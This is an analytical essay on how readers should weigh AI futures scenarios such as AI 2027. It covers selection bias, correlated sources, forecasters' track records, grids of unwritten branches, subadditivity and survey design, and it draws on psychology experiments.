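Reweighting also can't recover a kind of scenario that is missing from the set. If the set contains no muddled middle, its count is zero, and zero divided by any weight is still zero. Readers of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios therefore have to find the world it discarded some other way, such as by listing the missing branches.

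### When twenty texts count as two

So far we have treated each scenario as a separate piece of evidence. But scenarios that share authors, reviewers or sources also share mistakes, so we may learn little more from twenty of them than from one or two.

Suppose that n authors each estimate the year of some event, that each estimate has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. Adding up the errors gives a variance of nσ² for the authors taken singly, plus n(n − 1)rσ² for all the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

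σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m *independent* estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the n correlated ones are worth, which is the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 texts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Texts read | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
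| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between texts is r, reading more of them never raises the effective number of independent texts above 1/r. When r is 0.5, going from 5 texts to 100 adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent text.

Treating dependent texts as independent can make a reader far too confident. Suppose each of 20 texts has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of some claim. If the texts were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 3,300, enough to raise the claim's probability from 10% to 99.7%. If the texts together carry only as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, the combined ratio is roughly 2.2, and the probability rises from 10% to 19%.

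The formula uses the same r for every pair of texts, but real scenarios come in clusters. The value r measures the correlation between errors, not conclusions, so twenty people who all give the same correct date don't share an error. Nobody knows r for AI scenarios, so the table is more useful for showing how much shared errors could matter than for calculating anything.

Readers can still look for connections between scenarios. Shared authorship, as with Kokotajlo's scenarios, is easy to spot, but the influence of reviewers is harder to see. The many people who commented on *AI 2027* probably made it better, but their involvement also made them less independent of it. If one of them later praises the scenario or writes a similar one, that is only partly independent support. Sources can overlap too. *AI 2027* opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all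 predicted AGI within five years, and it lists experience at OpenAI among the things that informed the story. Someone who hears about short timelines from an OpenAI executive, and then from a scenario whose lead author used to work there, may not have heard two fully independent views.

### Whether people make these corrections

Psychologists and economists have found in laboratory experiments that people often fail to correct for evidence they can't see, even when told that they are seeing only part of it.

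In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a single case of a welfare recipient, telling some that it was highly typical and others that it was highly atypical. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports that the case had the same influence on both groups' attitudes to welfare recipients in general. People who were told the case was atypical should have given it little weight.

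On launch day, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave the scenario a similar label, suggesting that people read it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would be slower. If readers treat such labels as Hamill's participants did, the advice will have had little effect on their conclusions.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) made the missing evidence as obvious as they could. They gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes, such as a union representative suing a drugstore for false arrest, and asked how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Most students read only one side's or neither's, and the instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read more. The arguments added no facts to the summaries, so the missing side's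 case was fairly easy to guess.

Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Both groups were more confident than students who had read both sides, giving 90% confidence ranges that were 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1. Their predictions were no more accurate, and students who had read only the plaintiff's side did worse. People apparently feel more certain when they hear a coherent story than when they hear an argument with two sides. When actors delivered longer versions of the arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes.

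Brenner and his co-authors then tried a small remedy. Before predicting, half of a new group of 149 students answered one question about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. The predictions of students who saw the plaintiff's side and those who saw the defendant's differed by 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker. So the problem was that they hadn't thought about the other side until asked, not that they had dismissed it.

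*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied this problem with an arithmetic task, so people's errors could be measured exactly. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, adding others if fewer than three did, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had passed a quiz on it. Someone who had guessed "high" could therefore infer that each hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, and count it as 70, the average of the three.

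In one round, a participant who guessed "high" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The visible numbers average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 brings the average to 110, the true answer. The median answer was 110 in a control group of 38 people who saw a 70 on the screen for each hidden number, and 120 among the 74 people who had to remember the hidden numbers for themselves.

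Few people corrected halfway, though the 120 could give the impression that everyone did. Of the participants who followed a consistent method, 87% either made the full correction or ignored the hidden numbers. Most could do the calculation, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100.

Enke scored neglect from 0, for fully correcting for the hidden numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. People who first completed six rounds with feedback did no better, but simpler numbers helped. A one-line hint to pay attention to the draws the computer had not shown also helped, cutting average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

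Unlike Enke's participants, readers of AI scenarios don't know the selection rule. López-Pérez and his co-authors tested what difference that makes. Each of their 186 participants had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, all equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one, but each blue one only 10% of the time. One group knew the exact rule, another knew that some draws were hidden but not which, and the last didn't know that any were hidden. Since one in three urns should have 60 red balls, roughly one in three guesses should have been 60.

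| What participants knew | Share of guesses at 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

Knowing the rule solved the problem, while the vague warning made no significant difference. The guesses in the two lower rows also got worse as the rounds went on, because more data from a biased source made the wrong answer look better supported. By the end, many people had seen almost entirely red samples from urns they knew couldn't be more than 60% red, and their confidence rose anyway. On average they were as confident as the people who knew the rule.

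This is consistent with Enke's result, even though his hint was hardly more detailed than the vague warning. His participants already knew how the computer chose what to show, so they needed only a reminder to do the calculation, while the people given the vague warning lacked the information to do it.

A reader who knows only that AI scenarios are "a skewed sample" is like the second group, and may just become surer of the wrong answer by reading more of them. It probably helps to replace that general warning with a specific guess, such as "catastrophes are two to ten times more likely to be written about", and work through the consequences. However, nobody has tested this on scenario readers, and a guessed rule can be wrong, whereas the first group was given the true one.

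Experiments on repeated and correlated information support the same conclusion. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people count correlated reports as if they were separate, so their beliefs react too strongly to the "telling and re-telling of stories". Most participants had the mathematical skills to find the right answer but approached the problem wrongly once it became moderately complex. Directing their attention to the correlation and the independent signals underneath it changed their beliefs substantially.

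Telling people to discount repeated information may not help much. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, 84 people rated several options after researchers had selectively repeated some of the information about them. Repetition raised the ratings of the weaker options and lowered those of the better ones, and telling participants to discount repeated items reduced the effect only slightly. Someone reading about AI is therefore likely to do better by tracing a claim to its original source than by resolving not to be swayed by hearing it often.

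### Forecasters who became famous for being right

Selection also affects which authors get read. Many people read *AI 2027* partly because Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, had held up so well. But few people had heard of that post before events began to match it. If hundreds of others wrote similar posts in 2021 and got everything wrong, nobody is recommending them now.

Advertisements for investment funds can also be skewed samples. López-Pérez and his colleagues describe an advertisement for two successful funds from a company that runs 28 others. They also cite Koehler and Mercer's finding that both novice and expert investors respond to such advertisements as if the company hadn't picked its most successful funds. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found that people in an investment game strongly neglected selection when learning from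 others' outcomes. The problem got worse when the others were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors reject bad projects, so only good results are visible.

Kokotajlo's post had real successes. By his own team's account it anticipated chain-of-thought (models that write out their reasoning before answering), inference scaling (spending more computing power on each answer), sweeping controls on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander's launch post first announces that "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The export controls arrived in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Both dating errors made the forecast too slow. (Alexander also puts the post two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was about fifteen months.)

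The chip controls appear on both lists, as a success because they happened and as a miss because they happened a year and a half early. Either classification is defensible, but a scorer who chooses after the fact can make the record look better or worse. These scorers are Kokotajlo's co-authors, so they have some reason to be generous. However, they volunteer the misses, and Alexander writes that the team doesn't expect to "get as lucky as last time".

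The forgotten attempts matter because they would show how rare forecasting skill is. Suppose 100 people wrote detailed AI scenarios in 2021, and a good forecaster had a 30% chance of a record like Kokotajlo's, while anyone else had a 1% chance of getting there by luck. If 20 of the 100 were good, we would expect 6 successes from skill and 0.8 from luck, so a successful author would have an 88% chance of being a good forecaster. If only 2 were good, we would expect 0.6 from skill and 0.98 from luck, and the chance would fall to 38%. There seems to be no count of the attempts made in 2021. Alexander names two earlier writers of scenarios like *AI 2027*, L Rudolf L and Josh C, so at least some other people were writing them.

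One could reply that luck is a poor explanation for such a detailed success. Suppose the post made eight specific predictions that all came true, and a guesser had a 40% chance of getting each one right. If the predictions were independent, a guesser would have a 0.4^8, or about 0.07%, chance of getting all eight right. Even if only 2 of the 100 forecasters were good, an author who got all eight right would have a 90% chance of being one of them.

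But the predictions weren't independent. Costlier training runs, models that reason in writing and heavier use of computing power all fit one bet, that language models would keep improving as companies spent more on them. If a guesser had a 25% chance of making that bet, and then a 75% chance of getting each of the other seven predictions right, they would get the whole record by luck 3.3% of the time, and the 90% would fall to about 16%. Details are strong evidence against luck only when each could have been wrong independently of the others. The chip controls are a better example of such a detail, since rapid progress in AI didn't guarantee any particular response from the US government.

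Making the bet may have reflected skill, since few people made it so explicitly in 2021. Alexander also says that OpenAI hired him about a year after the post, and links the hiring to it. If that's right, at least one well-informed employer picked him out before ChatGPT existed and before most of the predictions could have come true, so hindsight can't explain the choice.

On balance, the record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on how language models develop. It's a weaker reason to trust him on how societies react, since his propaganda forecast failed, and it's barely evidence on whether an AI would take over, since nothing in the post's first years tested that. His later forecasts are easier to judge than his first ones because thousands of people were watching him by April 2025, so *AI 2027* can't be a forecast that people noticed only because it came true.

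### Testing the arguments separately

All these discounts apply to what a reader infers from a text's existence and authorship, not to arguments and data the reader can check. If a scenario includes a graph of computing power used in AI training, the graph is right or wrong regardless of why the scenario became popular.

Most texts contain both kinds of evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes informed *AI 2027*. A reader can redo the trend extrapolations from published figures. Readers have to take the experience at OpenAI on trust, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio, along with the past successes and most of the feedback. The wargames fall in between, since other people can run the same exercise and see whether they get the same result.

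Once a reader has checked some data, the author's authority on that point should mostly stop counting as separate evidence. The risk officer's warning had a ratio of 3 because she had seen the trading records. If she publishes the records and the reader also arrives at a ratio of 3 after studying them, multiplying the two ratios to get 9 would count the same records twice.

Checkable data can still be a biased selection. An author may quote only the trends that suit the story, and all of them may be accurate, as each side's arguments were in the jury experiment. It helps here, as it did there, to ask how strong the best reply would be from someone who had looked for the opposite trends.

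The opposite mistake is to reject an argument because one can explain why someone made it. Fergnani openly says that his essay is meant to increase public interest in futures studies, his own field. We therefore learn less from the fact that he wrote it, but his reasoning is no worse. Similarly, if emotion drives much of the alarm about AI, as he suggests, the number of alarmed public figures is weaker evidence than it looks, but showing that they are wrong would still take a separate argument.

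## Finding the branches that were never written

Reweighting the available scenarios can't add a kind of future that nobody wrote about, so readers have to look for it themselves. They can negate a scenario's premises one at a time, lay out several premises in a grid to see which combinations have no scenario, and reserve some probability for futures they haven't listed.

### Negating one premise at a time

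Start with a scenario's list of premises. Suppose that the first one fails, then that the first holds and the second fails, and so on down the list. For the race ending of *AI 2027*, with the invented probabilities from the earlier worked example, this gives six futures:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't fully automate programming in 2027 | 80% |
| It does, but superintelligence takes much longer than a year to follow | 20% × 60% = 12% |
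| Superintelligence follows quickly, but its goals suit people or someone fixes them in time | 8% × 40% = 3.2% |
| The AIs' goals conflict with people's, and the committee votes to slow down | 4.8% × 35% = 1.7% |
| The committee votes to carry on, but the AIs fail to take control | 3.1% × 25% = 0.8% |
| The race ending | 2.3% |

Exactly one of the six outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities add up to 100% without adjustment. *AI 2027* covers the last row and, in its hopeful ending, part of the fourth. It doesn't cover the first row, which has most of the probability.

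That row is also far too broad to count as one branch. A premise can fail because the event comes later, because it never comes, or because something else happens instead. If AI automates programming in 2029, much the same story might follow two years late, but if AI still can't do it in 2060, the story would be very different.

Unstated premises are harder to negate because the reader has to notice them first. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed one and asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies in Plan A. The commenter argued that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, could supply the legal authority, and that a country that once banned alcohol is capable of drastic measures. A takeover would also be a simple promise for a candidate to make to voters who dislike AI companies. The comment is only a few paragraphs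 long, but it contains enough to start a scenario.

### A grid of 36 futures

Negating one premise at a time makes it easy to overlook futures that differ from the story in several ways at once. Morphological analysis includes them by using a grid. You choose a few questions, list the possible answers to each, and treat every combination of answers as a cell. The Centre for Future Generations used a large version of this method to get its 512 combinations.

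A small grid for the example texts might use four questions:

- When does superintelligence arrive? By 2030, between 2031 and 2050, or later or never.
- How do the United States and China deal with each other over AI until then? They race, they agree on limits, or they do neither.
- Who runs the leading American AI projects? Companies or the government.
- Do people keep control of AI? Yes or no.

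That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells.

| Arrival and US–China relations | Companies, control kept | Companies, control lost | Government, control kept | Government, control lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2027*, race ending | – | – |
| By 2030, limits | – | – | – | – |
| By 2030, neither | – | – | – | – |
| 2031–2050, race | – | – | – | – |
| 2031–2050, limits | Plan A | – | – | – |
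| 2031–2050, neither | – | – | – | – |
| Later or never, race | *AI as Normal Technology* | – | – | – |
| Later or never, limits | *AI as Normal Technology* | – | – | – |
| Later or never, neither | *AI as Normal Technology* | – | – | – |

*AI as Normal Technology* takes up three cells because its argument doesn't depend on how the United States and China get along. *What 2026 looks like* is missing because its story stops too early to answer most of the questions.

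The texts cover 6 of the 36 cells. All 18 cells on the government side are empty, so the commenter's point about Plan A also applies to *AI 2027*. An empty cell means only that these texts don't cover it, so the next step is to search for others that do.

A reader can cross out any cells that contradict themselves, but it's easy to cross out too many. For example, superintelligence could arrive by 2030 despite an agreement on limits that should have delayed it, because one country might sign and then cheat in a secret data centre. It helps to try writing two or three sentences of story for a cell before discarding it.

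In a large grid nobody can do this for every cell, so analysts usually look for pairs of answers that can't go together. This saves work, but one mistake can remove many plausible futures. With nine yes-or-no questions, ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, a quarter of the grid.

Thirty of the 36 cells are empty, but that doesn't mean the future has a 30/36 chance of landing in one of them. Adding an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as one about the weather, could double the number of empty cells without making the futures they cover any more likely.

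### Social conflict, a question the grid left out

A grid can reveal gaps only along the questions its maker thought to ask. The 36 cells have no place for strikes, riots or voters who turn against AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Jedlička finds the same kind of omission in accounts of gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles, with no sudden seizure of power. He examines two such accounts from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

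He mainly objects that the feedback in both accounts only makes things worse. AI weakens institutions, the weaker institutions cope less well with AI, and nobody pushes back hard enough to matter. He thinks such passivity is unlikely given history. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and unions have already gone on strike over AI.

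Jedlička describes several places where a gradual story could branch:

- People whose income depends on AI companies might form a political bloc to defend AI, and people who lose work or status might form one against it.
- Europe's labour protections might absorb job losses that cause unrest elsewhere, while the Chinese Communist Party might simply restrict deployment.
- Some people may become attached to AI companions, while others feel that AI is taking away their freedom and rebel.

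He also proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which the *expectation* of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction that AI will take over could provoke resistance that prevents the takeover, whereas a rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins it.

The paper makes a good case that these branches exist but a weaker one that they are likely. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Opposition to AI would have to succeed where the Luddites failed to redirect the technology, and he doesn't estimate how often that happens. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt but dismiss it on the assumption, which readers can examine, that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it.

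Jedlička admits that he doesn't turn his list into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. The grid can partly serve as one. Adding a fifth question, whether organised opposition changes how AI develops, doubles the grid to 72 cells, and each example text then has to be checked against the new question. Plan A, for instance, touches on public opinion, since AI is a big issue in its presidential campaign.

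### Why "none of these" gets too little probability

Some futures will fall outside a grid, however many questions it has. An explicit "none of these" category covers them, but people tend to underestimate how much belongs in it.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed this with cars that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches. Theirs had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a final branch for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

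People who saw the full tree put about 8 failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39 failures to those branches, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put 14 there and spread most of the rest over the branches they could still see. For example, they assigned 43 failures to the battery, compared with the first group's 26.

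Professional mechanics did better, but when three branches were missing, their "other" category grew only about half as much as it should have. A later study of the same error, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still biased. An AI researcher reading a list of AI futures will probably also underestimate what is missing, though by less than a non-expert would.

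Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people judge *descriptions* of events, and that the same event can seem more or less probable depending on how someone describes it. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

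where s is the support. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the parts brings to mind evidence that the general description didn't.

Suppose the scenarios on a reader's list have a total support of 9 and "something else" has a support of 1, so the reader gives "something else" a probability of 10%. The reader then splits it into a war that halts chip production, a collapse in investment, a government takeover of the AI companies, and anything else. If the first three have a support of 1 each and the last has 0.5, the total is 3.5, and the probability rises to 3.5 / 12.5, or 28%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the world.

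People's real judgments show this pattern. doc.surf's *Subadditivity effect* describes an experiment on causes of death in the United States. One group gave a probability of 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Another group gave 58% to natural causes as a whole. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the split total was closer to the truth. A rival theory from 2012 attributes the effect to random noise in how people turn evidence into estimates. Under either theory, a reader with a list of scenarios has the same practical problem.

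Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, so it may help to ask "in how many of 100 possible futures?" This doesn't eliminate the effect, since the fault-tree questions were already about frequencies. Readers can also run the car experiment on themselves by estimating the probabilities for a full list, putting it away for a week, then crossing out one branch and estimating again. The crossed-out branch's probability should move to "none of these". If only a third of it does, "none of these" is probably too small in the full list as well.

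### A survey with nothing below "slow"

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question in its November 2025 report had only three options for the level of AI capability at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress.

Even the slow level was fairly ambitious. AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could review research literature as well as a capable PhD student, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. But AI rarely solved difficult problems in new ways, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still came from human-run labs.

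Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey offered nothing slower than its "slow" scenario. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate until 2031 had no matching option. Bouchard also suspected that calling so much progress "slow" would shift people's idea of what normal progress looks like.

One of the report's authors replied in the comments that the question asked which scenario *best matched* reality, so "slow" included anything slower. The author thought the panelists could understand this, and added that each extra scenario makes a survey more tiring and the answers worse. Other questions covered a wider range. Some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already come true.

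This answers part of the objection, since every possible future does have a best match. But it means the slow option also served as "none of these" for everything below it, so its share can't show how many respondents expected stagnation. It also doesn't settle whether the labels influenced the answers. As Bouchard said, the institute would have to ask the question in at least two versions to find out.

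The institute also made a mistake when it first reported the results. It said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. But the question had asked what *percentage of panelists* would choose each option at the end of 2030, so that the institute could score the answers then. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal explains why an expected share of votes is not a probability.

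Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

23% × 85% + 77% × 20% = 35%

The institute scored answers by their squared error, so her best answer was this average, 35%. If another expert had the same view of the panel but answered 23%, they would be giving rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

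Few respondents probably worked this out. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks others probably did too, so it's unclear what the figures measure. In early December 2025 the institute corrected its wording, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". It also maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a question that can be scored. A fourth option for progress below "slow" would have addressed Bouchard's complaint.

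By the end of 2026, however, the missing option looked much less likely than Bouchard had thought. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard had guessed that the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 was well below 0.1%. A year later, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some famous open problems in mathematics. In programming and mathematics, AI has passed the slow scenario's description four years early. Robots may take longer. When Bouchard wrote, forecasters on Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, although the slow scenario describes a less capable one.

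Bouchard was right that the survey lacked a branch but, on this evidence, badly wrong about how probable that branch was. The survey should still have included the option, because some informed people in 2025 did expect very little progress, and the survey was meant to find out how many.

### Why nobody wrote it

Whether a branch's absence is evidence against it depends on why nobody wrote it. Some branches are missing because they are dull, as many slow futures are, but that doesn't make them less likely.

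Other branches are missing because nobody has a motive to write them. AI companies have little reason to commission a story in which their products stop improving, and AI safety campaigners have little reason to spend a year on one in which the danger goes away by itself. The Centre for Future Generations said it left out a world without large-scale misuse for a similar reason. Nobody would have written these branches even if they were likely, so their absence is not evidence that they are unlikely.

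A branch may also be missing because people have tried to write it and failed, which does count against it. If every version needs a government to act against its own interests for no reason, or a technology to be both too weak to matter and strong enough to transform the economy, the branch may be impossible.

One failed attempt to write a branch is only modest evidence that no coherent version exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave up on writing a long slowdown into *AI 2027*, but fifteen months after it came out, some of them published *Plan A*, which has one. They still consider its deal with China unlikely, so their earlier difficulty did reflect a real problem with the branch.

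Readers can test a missing branch by trying to write a page of it, with dates and reasons for what each government and company does. If they get stuck, they can ask someone who finds the branch plausible how it could continue from there. A page is enough to expose most contradictions, and the writer probably won't become too attached to something that short.

### When the probabilities add up to more than 100%

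A branch tends to seem more probable once someone has imagined it, so looking for new branches can distort a reader's estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect when he tested scenario exercises on experts, as he reports in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment*. Imagining more branches made the experts raise the probabilities of those branches without lowering the others enough, so the totals went above 1. Consultants use such exercises to make businesspeople less overconfident, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary of the chapter (Econlib, 2006).

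In most of the book, the "foxes", who draw on many ideas, predict better than the "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The scenario exercises are the exception, because foxes were especially vulnerable to them. Foxes are good at seeing how almost anything could happen, so they gave too much probability to too many things.

The simplest repair is to divide each probability by the total:

new probability = old probability / sum of all the old probabilities

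This makes sense only if the branches exclude each other. Rain tomorrow can have a 60% chance and wind a 70% chance, because both can happen. One way to make AI futures exclusive is to ask which of several events will happen *first*. Suppose a reader asks this about the years to 2035, imagines some possibilities, and writes down the first column of numbers below.

| What happens first | Judged | Rescaled | Rescaled with "none of these" held at 20% |
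|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds superintelligence | 35% | 25% | 23% |
| The US and China agree on limits | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| The US government takes over the leading projects | 25% | 18% | 17% |
| AI progress stalls for three years | 40% | 29% | 27% |
| None of these | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Total | 140% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by 1.4 gives the second column, but it also shrinks "none of these", which people already tend to underrate. A reader who chose that estimate carefully can keep it at 20% and reduce the others to total 80%, as in the last column.

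Rescaling probabilities to total 100% doesn't undo the effect of splitting a branch. In the causes-of-death experiment, natural causes got 58%, which leaves 42% for everything else. If natural causes are split into three parts, the estimates for those parts add up to 73%, so the total becomes 115%. After rescaling, natural causes still have 63%, five points more than before, just because they were described in more detail. A reader who lists six kinds of catastrophe and one kind of "things turn out fine" for AI has the same problem.

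Readers can avoid this by rescaling in stages. They first judge the broad categories and make them add up to 100%, then divide each category's share among its parts in proportion to their judged probabilities. Cancer would get 58% × 18/73, or about 14%, heart attack 17% and other natural causes 26%, which add up to 58% before rounding. The broad judgment may be wrong, as it was here, but readers can correct it with evidence about the whole category, and the category's share no longer depends on how many parts someone happened to name.

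Some evidence suggests that repairing probabilities this way helps. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, the average error of intelligence analysts' probabilities fell by 61% after researchers made each analyst's numbers consistent and then combined the analysts' judgments. Someone who only rescales their own numbers will probably gain less, because the 61% includes the benefit of combining. In the same study, analysis of competing hypotheses, a well-known method for making analysts weigh several explanations, didn't improve accuracy.

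People can also learn to consider a wider range of scenarios while keeping their probabilities consistent. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a training course for forecasting tournament participants that took less than an hour a year. The version on scenarios taught them to question assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Collins considers the tournament training one of the rare cases where teaching people to overcome their biases has worked.

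## What vivid reading does to probability judgements

The experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises gave branches more probability after imagining them, though they had learned no new facts about the future. Psychologists have several explanations for this kind of shift. A story can leave readers with examples that come to mind easily, or make an outcome easier to picture. It can also prompt them to explain the outcome to themselves, or absorb them so much that they stop raising objections. These mechanisms often work together, but the evidence for them varies, and some of it has little to do with probability.

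### Ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "bake".

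Across their experiments, which had 877 participants, ease of recall was generally correlated with real frequency. Judging frequency by ease of recall is therefore sensible, but it fails when something else makes examples easy to recall, as a gripping scenario can. Someone who has just finished *AI 2027* can recall an AI takeover in detail, but probably has no comparable memory of a world in which AI progress stalls in 2028.

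People who find recall easy usually also recall more examples, so it's hard to tell which of the two affects their judgement. A later experiment separated them by asking people to recall times when they had been assertive or unassertive. Those who recalled twelve unassertive episodes rated themselves as *more* assertive than those who recalled twelve assertive ones. Finding twelve unassertive episodes was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't timid. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave people a reason to discount the feeling of difficulty.

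Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many studies of the ease-of-retrieval effect and found that the feeling of ease accounts for only about a third of it. They also found signs that selective publication had inflated the effect. If the effect carries over to AI, a reader who struggles to list twenty ways that AI could go wrong may end up less worried than one who quickly thinks of three.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

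*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Neither group received any news about the campaign during the experiment, so the difference came from the imagining.

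Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game than those who imagined a bad one, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, thought the event more likely to happen to them. In their best-known experiment, homeowners in Tempe, Arizona, either heard about the advantages of cable television or imagined themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. This is a large effect on behaviour, but imagining cable television may have made it more appealing without changing what people thought was likely to happen.

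Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely. According to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people often judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct a path to it, and rate it as unlikely if they struggle. This makes futures with a clear plot seem more likely. A slow accumulation of small regulatory changes could be as likely as a coup, but it is much harder to picture.

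Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In the first demonstration, described by Hirt and Markman, Ross and colleagues (1977) had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why something might have happened later in a patient's life. Some explained a suicide, and others a contribution to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it was more likely. Researchers have since found the same effect with elections, sports and social theories. In one study, explaining a theory made people more confident in it, and the effect was still present a week later.

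Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these experiments and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. (Tešić and Hahn also describe the finding as consistent, but they cite Koehler among their sources, so their support is only partly independent.) In his view, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits what they know. While doing so, they interpret evidence in its favour, look for more evidence that supports it, and neglect the alternatives. This would explain why students in Carroll's experiments who both imagined and explained the event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it, since both tasks involve temporarily treating the event as real.

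To estimate a scenario's probability from its premises, readers have to suppose that the earlier premises are true while they judge the next one. If Koehler is right, supposing that something is true can raise people's confidence in it. Yudkowsky warned that people don't really make the supposition, which makes their estimates too low, but Koehler's review suggests that they may also fail to drop it afterwards, which would make the estimates too high.

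### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied what happens when a story takes up all of a reader's attention, feelings and mental images. They called this state transportation and measured it with 15 questions, such as whether readers could easily picture the events.

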